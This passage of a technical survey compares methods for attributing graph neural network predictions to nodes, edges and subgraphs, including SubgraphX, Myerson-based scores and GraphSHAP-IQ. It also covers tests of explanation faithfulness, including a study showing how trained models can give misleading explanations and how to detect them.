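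Monte Carlo tree search guides the choice of nodes. At each step, SubgraphX picks the removal $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+\lambda\,R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average score so far of the final subgraphs reached through removal $a$, $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph left after $a$, and $C(a)$ is the number of times the search has chosen $a$. The second term favours removals that the search has rarely tried.

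To score a subgraph, SubgraphX treats it as one player and every nearby node as another. It draws 100 random sets of the nearby nodes, measures how much the predicted probability changes when the subgraph joins each set, and averages the changes. Absent nodes keep their edges but get zero features. (The samples have to come from random orders of the players to give Shapley weights. Choosing every subset with equal probability estimates a different average.)

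In a network with $L$ layers, "nearby" means within $L$ steps of the subgraph, which is too narrow for graph classification. In the example sentence, "Nobody" and "film" are two steps apart, but in a one-layer network both send a message to "liked" and can interact there. When SubgraphX scores "Nobody" alone, it leaves "film" out of the players and sets its features to zero in every sample.

Yuan and colleagues timed the method on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each:

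| Method | Time per molecule | Deletion fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX with all nodes as players | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

The paper reports that limiting the calculation to nearby nodes made the search 11 times faster. However, the version without the limit also used 1,000 samples per score instead of 100, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

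SubgraphX searches only connected subgraphs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) show in *GStarX* that it could therefore highlight only one of the two nitro groups in a molecule. In a negative film review, it could not have added "lameness" to the other words it had selected without including at least three neutral words. Their own method, also called GStarX, scores nodes individually and can select nodes that aren't connected. In the molecule, it chose only oxygen atoms, and the model gave "mutagenic" a probability 0.234 higher for these atoms than for the whole molecule. The oxygen atoms alone therefore seem to be enough for this model to predict mutagenicity, though a chemist would name the whole nitro group as the cause.

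### The Myerson value

The ordinary Shapley value ignores the graph when it forms groups. In 1977 Roger Myerson proposed an alternative for players who can cooperate only through links, as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) recounts. If a group falls into several connected pieces, its value is the sum of the values of the pieces:

$$v_G(S)=\sum_{R\in\mathcal C(S)}v(R)$$

Here $\mathcal C(S)$ is the set of connected components of $S$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value computed with $v_G$ instead of $v$. If $v(\emptyset)=0$, the Möbius interaction of any disconnected group under $v_G$ is zero.

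Zhang and colleagues motivate this kind of rule with a review that calls a film "good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". The parser links "not" to "good" only through "bad". The example below uses invented numbers to show how the rule works on such a chain.

| Words present | Model's output | Output under Myerson's rule |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −1 | −1 |
| good | 1 | 1 |
| not, bad | 1 | 1 |
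| bad, good | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −1 | 1 |
| all three | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley value of each word is 2/3. The Myerson values are 1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1 for "good". Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation shouldn't count the combination "not good" against "good", because nothing in the sentence links the two words directly. That is a good argument about the sentence, but the model computes −1 from these two words. The Myerson value replaces that −1 with the output of a model that treats unconnected words separately.

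*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) describes the assumption as additivity, meaning that disconnected groups of features contribute independently. A GNN with sum pooling and a linear output layer satisfies it if removing a node also removes its edges and the output for an empty graph is subtracted. The Shapley and Myerson values are then the same. They can differ if the model uses average pooling or a nonlinear output layer, or if masking hides a node's features but keeps its edges, since the masked node for "bad" still receives messages from both "not" and "good". A large gap between the two values is therefore useful evidence that the model combines nodes that are unconnected under the chosen grouping.

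*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extends the Myerson value to pairs of nodes. Its explainer, MAGE, first scores all pairs and then selects several connected groups of nodes with strong positive or negative scores. It needs model outputs only for connected sets. A chain of 20 nodes has 210 such sets, but a star of the same size has over 524,000, so MAGE also relies on sampling. On sentence graphs, it needed about 2,000 model runs per explanation and reached a deletion fidelity of 0.337, while SubgraphX needed 255,000 runs and reached 0.225.

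When Bui and colleagues replaced the Myerson-based pair scores with Shapley–Taylor scores, F1 on BA-2Motifs fell from 0.858 to 0.709. The correct explanations in that dataset are connected patterns, so the test favours a method that assumes connectedness. Bui and colleagues also acknowledge that their index ignores the number of layers, so it lets the two ends of a long connected chain interact even in a single-layer GNN.

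### Exact interactions from the receptive field

In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) derive the restriction from the network itself. The players are nodes. Masking replaces an absent node's features with the average over the graph's nodes and leaves the edges unchanged.

If a group $S$ contains a node $j$ outside node $i$'s receptive field, masking $j$ doesn't change $i$'s final vector. In the formula for $m(S)$, the term for each set without $j$ then cancels the term for the same set with $j$ added, because the two have opposite signs, and the interaction is zero. Sum or average pooling followed by a linear output layer only adds up the node vectors with fixed weights, so a group can interact in the final logit only if all its members lie within the receptive field of a single node.

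Their algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, runs the model once for each group that meets this condition. It computes the Möbius interactions from the outputs and converts them into Shapley values or interactions of any order. If the largest receptive field contains $k$ of the $n$ nodes, it needs at most $n\cdot2^k$ runs. For a chain of 20 nodes, the exact numbers are:

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | No restriction |
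|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs | 76 | 272 | 960 | 1,048,576 |

In a star, the centre's receptive field contains every node after one layer, so the method saves nothing.

Most molecules are shaped more like chains than stars. For one with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 model runs instead of about a billion. The next table shows roughly how many times fewer runs it needed on four datasets.

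| Dataset | Average nodes | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10² |
| Enzymes | 32.6 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10³ |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |

For dense graphs or deeper networks, the exact calculation can still require too much compute. In those cases, GraphSHAP-IQ leaves out interactions above a chosen size, which works best when small groups account for most of the output.

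The exact scores can reveal patterns that pair scores would obscure. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the ring's six carbon atoms together had the largest positive Möbius interaction. In a molecule that a GNN correctly classified as mutagenic, the interactions along the bonds of the nitro groups contributed the most, rather than the nitrogen atom alone.

The readout condition excludes max pooling, attention pooling and output networks with a hidden layer. The scores must also explain a logit rather than a probability, because softmax is nonlinear. Muschalik and colleagues tested a two-layer GCN with a nonlinear readout and found interactions between nodes that share no receptive field, though the scores for single nodes and small groups stayed similar. They warn that SubgraphX, GStarX and MAGE all assume such distant interactions are negligible, an assumption users should check when the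 readout is nonlinear.

### What node interactions reveal about edges

GraphSHAP-IQ never removes an edge, but its scores can show that message passing affected the prediction. If a GNN with a linear readout passed no messages, its logit would be a sum of one function per node, and every interaction between different nodes would be zero. A nonzero interaction therefore means that the model combined the nodes by message passing. This also holds when the GNN runs on top of a text encoder, provided that the masks replace the encoder's output vectors. Similarly, *Some Insights of Construction of Feature Graph to Learn Pairwise Feature Interactions* (Yamchote, Win and colleagues, 2025) found on synthetic data that GNNs needed edges between interacting features to model the interactions well.

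In the network for "A dull film with a brilliant ending", for example, only the two linked pairs of words have nonzero Möbius interactions. With a zero baseline, these interactions equal the edge scores.

Zero interactions don't prove that a model ignored its edges. Model A, the linear network that depended heavily on its edges, has no interactions. With a zero baseline, it has the same Shapley values as model B, which ignored its edges.

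An interaction also doesn't show which route information took through the graph, because information from two nodes can meet along several walks. To find the route, one can treat edges as the players and suppress messages along absent edges. The receptive-field argument should still apply, since suppressing a message can affect only the nodes it would have reached. Muschalik and colleagues leave edge removal to future work.

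### A learned substitute for the model

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) avoids the linear-readout condition by training a simpler surrogate, a tensor network, to imitate the model's outputs on a sample of masked graphs. The tensor network has a small table of numbers for each node, and the tables of linked nodes share an index with $\chi$ possible values. Once trained, it gives Shapley values and interactions without further runs of the original model.

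On Mutagenicity graphs with up to 20 nodes, the estimated Shapley values had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 with the exact values, and the estimated pair interactions averaged 0.969. Heidari and Rabusseau report similarities above 0.99 for Shapley values estimated from as few as 50 model runs. Triple interactions were harder to estimate, with a similarity of 0.48 when masks were sampled uniformly and 0.91 when the sample included masks that differed only at the ends of an edge or the corners of a triangle.

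The surrogate also assumes that if cutting $c$ edges separates two parts of the graph, the interaction between them has rank at most $\chi^c$. This rank is closely related to the separation rank of Razin and colleagues, so a split with a high walk index may need a larger $\chi$. Measuring the fit on held-out masked graphs is a useful check, but Heidari and Rabusseau caution that higher-order interactions can be wrong even when the fit is good.

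The time savings are less clear. For one query about a graph, the surrogate took 197.8 seconds in total and GraphSHAP-IQ took 11.6. For 100 queries about the same graph, the surrogate took 406.7 seconds and GraphSHAP-IQ took 1,158.1. But the GraphSHAP-IQ time for 100 queries includes a new computation for every query, although one could store its Möbius interactions and convert them as needed.

### Groups of edges

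In July 2026 Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) addressed edges that work together in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*. Their method, SeeExplainer, first divides the graph into groups called granular balls:

1. It takes the $\sqrt n$ nodes with the highest degrees as centres and assigns every other node to one of them by breadth-first search, which moves outwards one step at a time.
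2. It tries to split each ball in two around its two highest-degree nodes. It accepts the split if the ratios of edges to nodes in the two halves add up to more than the ratio in the whole ball, and then repeats the step on each half.
3. It deletes each ball, and each edge between balls, and measures the drop in the model's output.
4. It keeps everything whose deletion causes a larger drop than deleting a single edge does on average.

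The first two steps don't use the model, so the groups reflect the density of the graph rather than what the model combines. The threshold doesn't test for synergy either, because the combined effect of a ball of five independent edges, each with an average effect, easily exceeds that of one average edge.

Comparing a group's score with the sum of its edges' scores wouldn't solve the problem if the scores come from deletion. In the nitro example, where both bonds are necessary, deleting either one or both lowers the output by 1, so the group scores 1 while the individual bond scores sum to 2. In the network where one bond is enough, the group scores 1 and each bond scores 0. Under deletion, a group that scores more than the sum of its edges therefore indicates redundancy, the opposite of synergy.

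SeeExplainer had the highest fidelity on all ten datasets for both GIN and GCN. Fidelity here is the drop in output after deleting the explanation minus the drop after keeping only the explanation. On Mutagenicity with a GIN, SeeExplainer scored 78.6, and the next best method, EiG-Search, scored 55.6. The other methods had to meet five sparsity levels, the strictest of which left only 10% of the graph. SeeExplainer apparently returned the same subgraph at every level, since its scores hardly changed, so its advantage may come partly from larger explanations.

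For a pair of edges, measuring their interaction is a more direct test. We can run the model on the full graph, without the first edge, without the second, and without both, then combine the four outputs as in the nitro example. This gives the pair's interaction when all other edges are present. Computing all the interactions among ten candidate edges takes 1,024 runs, which is often feasible after a method that needs less compute has selected the candidates.

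### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Unit it scores | Cost | Is connectedness imposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley interactions | any group of nodes or edges | $2^n$ model runs | no |
| SubgraphX | one subgraph | about 78 s for a 25-atom molecule | yes, by the search |
| MAGE | pairs of nodes, then groups | about 2,000 runs for a sentence | yes, by the scores and the search |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | any group of nodes | 7,693 runs for one 30-atom molecule | no, but members must share a receptive field |
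| TN-SHAP-G | nodes and groups of nodes | 50 runs or more, plus training | no, but the surrogate favours interactions along edges |
| SeeExplainer | balls and the edges between them | one run per ball and per edge | within balls, but not for the whole explanation |

The summed walk scores from GNN-LRP are a cheaper way to score a subgraph that one has already chosen.

SubgraphX's connected explanations are easier to read, which may be reason enough for a chemist looking for a single fragment to use it. To test whether a model relies on connected structures, a method must also be able to return disconnected ones. For a shallow GNN with a linear readout, GraphSHAP-IQ is the best choice, because only the network's receptive fields limit which nodes can appear together in an explanation.

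## Testing whether the highlighted edges are the ones the model used

An edge attribution method ranks the edges even when the ranking is wrong. Nobody has the correct ranking for a trained model, so researchers test attributions indirectly. The tests below start with those that need only a few extra model runs and end with those that require complete retraining.

| Test | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
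|---|---|---|
| 1. Highlighted edges against random edges | The scores are uninformative, or the model hardly uses its edges | Other edges may matter even more |
| 2. Deletion fidelity and sufficiency | The model doesn't need the edges, or needs others as well | The explanation may include useless edges |
| 3. New restarts and training seeds | The explainer is noisy, or several sets of edges are equally good | A stable explainer can be wrong every time |
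| 4. Random model weights | The scores reflect the graph more than what the model learned | The scores may still be wrong for the trained model |
| 5. Planted motifs | The explainer misses the motif, or the model doesn't use it | Real data may be harder |
| 6. Retraining on reduced graphs | The edges are uninformative, or the rest of the graph contains the same information | The original model may not have used the edges |

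### Comparing with random edges

Model A, the small linear network with four fully linked nodes, outputs 10 with all six edges and 1 with none. The edges with the largest effects are 3–4, which contributes 2.1, and 2–4, which contributes 1.8. Suppose an explanation highlights these two.

Deleting them lowers the output from 10 to 6.1, so the deletion fidelity is 3.9. Keeping only these two edges gives 1 + 2.1 + 1.8 = 4.9, which is 5.1 below the original output. To judge these numbers, we need to compare them with the results for other pairs of edges:

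| Pair of edges | Deletion fidelity (higher is better) | Loss when only the pair remains (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pair | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Pair with the smallest effects | 2.1 | 6.9 |

A random pair already has an average deletion fidelity of 3.0, so the explanation adds only 0.9. Model B ignores its edges, so every pair has a deletion fidelity of 0 and a loss of 0, and any explanation counts as perfectly sufficient. Deleting all the edges first helps avoid being misled by this, because it shows how much of the output depends on them.

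The random edges should match the highlighted ones in number and, if possible, in the degrees of the nodes they join. Otherwise, a method that picks edges at well-connected nodes could beat the random baseline without using any information from the model.

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) ran this comparison for eight graph-learning methods on eight node-classification datasets. For each test node, they ranked the edges within two steps by the gradient of the output and selected the top 10%. The score is the harmonic mean of the drop in confidence when they masked these edges and 1 minus the change when they masked the others. For example, if the drop is 0.40 and the change is 0.10, the score is the harmonic mean of 0.40 and 0.90, or 0.55. If random edges give 0.05 and 0.30, they score 0.09, and the lift over random is 0.46, or 46 on the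 paper's scale.

The average lift was 31.3 for GFT and 24.3 for GIT, both pretrained graph models, and 27.2 for GraphSAGE. The other five methods, which include the GCN and the GAT, averaged 14.0 or less. Every method beat random edges on average, but often by a small margin.

A low lift doesn't prove that the gradients picked the wrong edges. If a classifier relies mostly on a node's own features, masking any set of edges hardly changes its confidence. If it uses a hundred neighbours about equally, masking any 10% of the edges has about the same effect. Deleting all the edges would distinguish these cases, because only the second classifier's output would change much.

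A self-explainable GNN has an extractor, which selects a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier, which predicts from that subgraph. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) examined several of these models and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper for the finding that the classifiers seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to the models' own explanations.

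### Why faithfulness measures disagree

Azzolin and colleagues write the common faithfulness measures in one general form. Sufficiency measures change the part of the graph outside the explanation, while necessity measures, such as deletion fidelity, change the explanation itself. Both average the resulting change in the output. The measures differ in which changes they allow and how they compare outputs. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, using a different set of allowed changes can move a score across its whole range.

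They also compared the explanations of three models on a synthetic dataset. When they deleted random edges outside the explanation and also replaced everything outside it with the corresponding part of another graph, LECI had the highest sufficiency, at 81 to GSAT's 78. When they only deleted random edges, GSAT led 84 to 82. The standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, so this reversal is weak evidence. The proof is stronger evidence, but it shows only that large disagreements can happen, not that they are common.

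In practice, deletion fidelity also fails to penalise useless edges. Suppose a one-layer network makes its prediction at "the" in the chain Nobody – liked – film – the. Only the edge from "film" can matter. An explanation that highlights just this edge gets the same score as one that highlights all three, because deleting either set of edges blocks the same message.

Robust fidelity, a variant that deletes each highlighted edge with a fixed probability, has the same weakness. If that probability is 30%, the relevant edge disappears in 30% of the draws for both explanations.

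Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of highlighted edges instead. Deleting a single edge removes the relevant edge from the short explanation every time, but from the long one only a third of the time. They base the number on the average graph size in the dataset, because basing it on the explanation or the individual graph would distort the comparison. When they extended GSAT's explanations from the top 30% to the top 90% of edges, robust fidelity rose from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

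Anyone who reports a fidelity score should therefore state how many edges they removed, how they removed them, and which output they measured.

### Repeating the explanation

When an explainer starts from random values, as GNNExplainer does, the overlap between repeated runs needs a baseline too. If two runs each select 10 of 100 edges at random, they will share one edge on average.

Low overlap between the edges selected in different runs can mean that the optimisation stopped too early or that several sets of edges preserve the prediction equally well. Testing the deletion fidelity and sufficiency of each run's edges helps tell these causes apart.

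Changing the training seed is a different test because it creates a new model. Two models with the same accuracy may use different edges, and a faithful explainer should then highlight different edges for each. One can check this by deleting the first model's highlighted edges from the second model's input, and vice versa. If each model's output changes more when its own highlighted edges are deleted, the explanations probably reflect a real difference between the models.

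Explanations of one model's predictions on 50 graphs aren't 50 independent results, because they share whatever is peculiar to that model's training run. Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer five times per graph, averaged over the runs and then over the graphs, and computed confidence intervals from the ten training seeds. Treating every graph as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

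### Replacing the weights with random ones

One test recomputes the edge scores after replacing the model's trained weights with random ones. If the scores stay almost the same, they can't depend much on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

In a GNN, some similarity between the edge scores before and after randomising the weights is normal. Edges outside the receptive field score zero whatever the weights are, and a GCN's fixed coefficients give more weight to messages between nodes with few neighbours. In Model A, an extreme example, the score of the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ is $w_2(x_u+x_v)$, so any positive $w_2$ produces the same ranking. The ranking therefore fails the test even though it is correct. Only the size of the scores changes. When $w_2$ goes from 0.3 to 0.7, their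 range goes from 0.9–2.1 to 2.1–4.9. The test should therefore compare sizes as well as ranks, and use several random draws.

Azzolin and colleagues show that even a perfectly faithful explanation can be uninformative. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. In an injective GNN, which always maps different neighbourhoods to different vectors, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is the node's whole receptive field, and for a prediction about a graph it is the whole graph. Neither depends on the learned weights. A useful explanation therefore has to be less than perfectly faithful, identifying a small set of edges that accounts for most of the output.

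### Planting a motif with a known answer

A planted-motif benchmark uses artificial graphs whose labels depend on a known pattern, and checks whether an explainer finds it. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, tested four explainers this way before applying them to breast cancer data. In their "hub" task, the signal is in a central node and its neighbours. In "pathway", it is in five connected nodes, and in "cascade", it grows along a series of five nodes. They trained a three-layer GNN for each task and measured the share of total absolute attribution on the planted nodes.

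| Explainer | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| LRP | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The graphs in the last two tasks have 12 nodes, so giving every node the same score would put 0.42 of the total score on the planted ones. The plain gradient and GNNExplainer barely beat that. The order of the methods was different in a fourth task, where the label depended on one node. The plain gradient ranked this node first in every test graph, GNNExplainer in 90% of them, and the other two methods in 70%.

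Higgins and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients and LRP are better at finding signals spread over several nodes. But the network may also use nodes other than the planted ones. A GNN applies the same weights at every node, so it may add up all 12 values. The gradient would then be about the same everywhere, which fits the measured 0.46. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by each node's value, so it would give the planted nodes higher scores because their values are larger than the background. The two methods could therefore give different results for the same network and both be correct.

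The network may also use less than the whole pattern. In the hub task, each neighbour has a value near 2 in one class and near −2 in the other, with noise of only 0.3, so a single neighbour is enough to predict the label. All four labels depend only on node values, so a network could solve every task without using an edge. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether explainers can detect that a network uses edges.

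Attribution results are also harder to interpret when the network is inaccurate. When Higgins and colleagues compared versions of LRP on the single-node task, the network was right only about 80% of the time. LRP ranked the correct node first in about 30% of the graphs, compared with 70% in the main test. We can't tell from these scores whether LRP did worse or the less accurate network relied less on that node.

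Benchmarks with planted edges have similar problems. In BA-2Motifs, graphs of one class contain a ring of five nodes, and graphs of the other contain a "house", which is the same ring with one extra edge. A network could detect only the extra edge and predict the ring class when it is absent. An explainer that highlights only this edge would score lower for omitting the other five edges of the house, even though it described the network correctly. A dataset can also contain a second pattern that predicts the label as accurately as the planted one.

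Before scoring explainers, researchers should check that the network uses the motif. If it does, removing the motif, moving it into other graphs, or breaking it by rewiring one edge should change the prediction accordingly. Kumar and Ramaswamy tested a network this way, without an explainer, using grids with scattered colours.

### Breast cancer genes

Real data has no planted answer to check explanations against. Higgins and colleagues trained a GNN on gene-expression data from 1,222 samples in The Cancer Genome Atlas, with genes as nodes and known associations between their proteins as edges. The GNN identified cancer with a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. They then checked whether the explainers highlighted the neighbourhoods of the well-known cancer genes TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC.

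| Explainer | Attribution in the neighbourhood relative to background | Ranking quality (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.4 to 11.2 times | about 0.3 |
| Plain gradient | about 2 times | about 0.6 |
| LRP | 1.6 to 2.9 times | about 0.4 |
| GNNExplainer | below 0.3 times | about 0.4 |

A random ranking would have an AUC of 0.5. Integrated Gradients gave a few neighbours very high scores but ranked the typical neighbour below genes elsewhere in the network. It is the best of the four methods in one column and the worst in another.

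Both columns measure plausibility, because they compare the scores with what biologists know about cancer. The genes that Integrated Gradients ranked highest were mostly involved in making proteins. Higgins and colleagues prefer a ranking that combines several explainers, because its top genes fit cancer biology better. But growing tumours make a lot of protein, and a classifier may well use that signal. If it does, the combined ranking would be less faithful even though it is more plausible.

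They also describe a pattern in which attribution peaks in a cancer gene's direct neighbours and not in the gene itself. Integrated Gradients gave all four genes a score of 0, and LRP and GNNExplainer gave 0 to BRCA1. A simpler explanation may be that the genes that scored 0 had input values of 0. All three methods multiply by the input in some way, so such a gene would score 0 whatever its importance. The plain gradient doesn't multiply by the input, and it gave ESR1 and TP53 high scores. Checking the four genes' input values would show whether this is the reason.

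Genes with more links tend to rank higher. The rank correlation between a gene's number of links and a score based on Integrated Gradients was 0.72. Higgins and colleagues recommend comparing each gene with others that have a similar number of links, and treat their candidate genes as hypotheses that need independent biological tests.

### Unfamiliar graphs and retraining

The main flaw of deletion tests is that they produce graphs unlike those in the training data. In an alkane, for instance, every carbon atom has four neighbours. A network trained on alkanes could contain a unit that counts a carbon atom's missing neighbours. This unit would output 0 for every training molecule, so training would never correct the weight on its output. Deleting one bond would switch the unit on and could change the prediction by an arbitrary amount. The bond would then look important, even though the unit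 had never affected a prediction before the deletion.

Random-edge baselines help, since deleting random edges also produces unfamiliar graphs. But the graphs may be unfamiliar in different ways, because deleting six bonds around one atom changes a molecule differently from deleting six bonds spread across it.

Di Mauro and colleagues list three attempts to repair deletion tests. One of them, robust fidelity, removes only a random part of the highlighted edges at a time and averages over many draws, so each graph stays closer to the original. It takes more model runs but no training. However, it can miss edges that substitute for each other. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction and each has a 30% chance of being removed, both are missing in only 9% of the draws. Their average effect is then small, even if the prediction requires one of them.

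Before the test, F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on graphs with random parts removed, so that the incomplete graphs in the test resemble graphs it has been trained on. This requires the training data and an additional training run. Fine-tuning also changes the model being explained, and it may change the behaviour under test, because training with random gaps discourages reliance on any single edge. Researchers should at least check that the original and fine-tuned models make the same predictions on complete graphs and respond similarly to small deletions.

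*GInX-Eval* retrains the model on graphs with the highlighted edges removed. If accuracy drops more than it does after removing random edges, the highlighted edges contained information about the label that the rest of the graph doesn't provide. This takes the most compute of these fixes, because every explainer and every level of removal needs its own models. Comparing three explainers at five levels with ten seeds takes 150 training runs.

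Like the control without edges, retraining tests a new model, which can learn to use whatever is left. If a review contains "dreadful" twice and the original model used only the first occurrence, an explanation that highlights the first is correct. It can still fail the test, because a model retrained without the first occurrence can use the second and lose no accuracy.

The pattern of removed edges can also reveal the label. Suppose an explainer highlights subject links in negative reviews and object links in positive ones. Once those links are removed, a retrained model can classify a review by checking which kind is missing. Accuracy then stays high, so the highlighted edges look useless. For these reasons, retraining is better suited to finding which edges are informative about the label than to testing an explanation of one particular model.

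### Explanations that encode the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that an explanation can determine a prediction without containing the reasons for it. Their finding applies to self-explainable GNNs, which seem to avoid the problems above because the classifier makes its prediction from the explanation itself.

In one example, the model has to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, both with no links. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts the answer from the colour of the selected node. Every prediction is correct, but the explanation consists of a node that is present in every graph and irrelevant to the task. The explanation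 doesn't show the extractor's count, which determines the prediction.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such solutions can be optimal for five published designs. Another model could swap the roles of the two colours and be just as accurate, so comparing explanations across training seeds might reveal such a solution.

The usual tests can miss an explanation that highlights parts of the graph the model didn't use. Suppose a model predicts whether a graph has more blue nodes than red. Given a graph with five red nodes, three blue nodes and one green node, it highlights the green node as its explanation. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, so blue is still not ahead and the prediction stays the same. Deleting edges doesn't change the counts either, so the explanation passes both tests.

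Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph, and records the largest change in the output across all the versions tried. If the explanation contained the real reasons, the prediction should stay the same in every version. In the example, a version with two of the red nodes and all three blue ones changes the model's prediction to violet, which shows that the explanation doesn't contain the real reasons.

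To compare the tests, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give irrelevant explanations, such as the punctuation in film reviews or the background in images of digits. A perfect test would reject all of these explanations. The table shows the share that each test rejected for GSAT, with up to 50 changes per graph.

| Test | Colour counting | Digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
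| Keep only the explanation | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| Delete the explanation | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Replace the rest with part of another graph | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Delete random edges from the rest | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| EST | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Of these five tests, EST rejected the most explanations on three datasets and came second on the molecules, but it rejected only half of the explanations in the colour task. More attempts per graph raised that rate to about 65%. EST can also reject a good explanation because one of the reduced graphs is unfamiliar to the model. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than trusting a false explanation.

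The same experiment shows that people who control a model's training can manipulate its explanations. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the explanations closely matched the ones chosen in advance, and accuracy mostly stayed within two points of normal training or improved. A model trained this way could use a protected attribute while displaying reasons that people find convincing, so checking that explanations match an expert's expectations doesn't protect against manipulation. An outside auditor should choose the tests, because a provider could pick one that its explanations pass.

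Irrelevant explanations can also arise when no one intends to deceive. When Azzolin and colleagues trained the models normally but encouraged small explanations, a model called SMGNN classified digits with 86.8% accuracy while highlighting the background, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations.

One can test explanations of an ordinary GNN in the same way, by keeping the highlighted edges, deleting many different subsets of the others, and recording the largest change in the margin. The comparison must also account for the explanation's size, because an explanation that includes the whole graph always passes. On the film reviews, EST rejected none of the normally trained GSAT's explanations, but each one was the entire review.

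## Inferring a model's biases from many attributions

An attribution describes one prediction, and even a faithful one may reflect something peculiar to that graph. A bias is a tendency across many graphs, so finding one takes many attributions and something to compare them with. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the dataset, ideally one that several rules can solve equally well.
2. Train networks that differ in architecture, and keep those that solve the task.
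3. Compute attributions for the same test graphs with every network.
4. Compare the scores with the properties that each rule would pick out, such as a node's degree or its membership in a motif.

If equally accurate networks match different properties, they have generalised from the same data in different ways. GraphMask applies a similar idea to the edges of a single model by counting edge types. Researchers at the University of Pisa have applied the whole procedure to node scores in a series of studies since 2024.

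### A second rule in common benchmarks

*XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) compares three networks. GIN and GraphConv are convolutional, meaning that each layer has its own trained weights. GraphConv, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also use, has separate weights for a node and its neighbours. The Graph Echo State Network (GESN) is recursive, meaning that it repeats a single layer until the node vectors settle. That layer keeps its random initial weights, and training adjusts only the final classifier.

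The networks had to recognise motifs attached to random trees. In BA2grid, one class has a 3 × 3 grid and the other has no motif. In BA-2Motifs, the motif is a house or a five-node ring. In GridHouse, one class has both a grid and a house, and the other has only one of them. All nodes in these three datasets have the same features. Every network reached 100% accuracy on the training and test data.

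The measure was plausibility, here the probability that a randomly chosen motif node scores higher than a randomly chosen node outside the motif. A random explainer gets about 0.5. GESN reached only 0.70 to 0.81 with Integrated Gradients and CAM, even though it classified every graph correctly.

The reason is that the average degree also separates the classes. A tree with $n$ nodes has $n-1$ edges, and every motif adds a fixed surplus:

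| Graph | Edges minus nodes | Average degree |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | −1 | $2-2/n$ |
| Tree with ring | 0 | 2 |
| Tree with house | 1 | $2+2/n$ |
| Tree with grid | 3 | $2+6/n$ |
| Tree with grid and house | 5 | $2+10/n$ |

With 25 nodes, the average degree is 2 for graphs with the ring and 2.08 for graphs with the house, matching the values that Fontanesi and colleagues report for BA-2Motifs. A network can therefore solve the task using average degree alone, without recognising a house. Fontanesi and colleagues built a second ground truth for this rule by marking the well-connected nodes, which pull the average above 2, and scored the same explanations against it.

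CAM, their other main explainer, uses the fact that with sum pooling and a linear classifier the logit is a sum over nodes:

$$z_c=\sum_v\theta_c\cdot h_v^{(L)}$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $c$, and each node's term is its score. The table gives the plausibility under both ground truths.

| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients, motif | Integrated Gradients, degree | CAM, motif | CAM, degree |
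|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid, GESN | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| BA2grid, GIN | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| BA2grid, GraphConv | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
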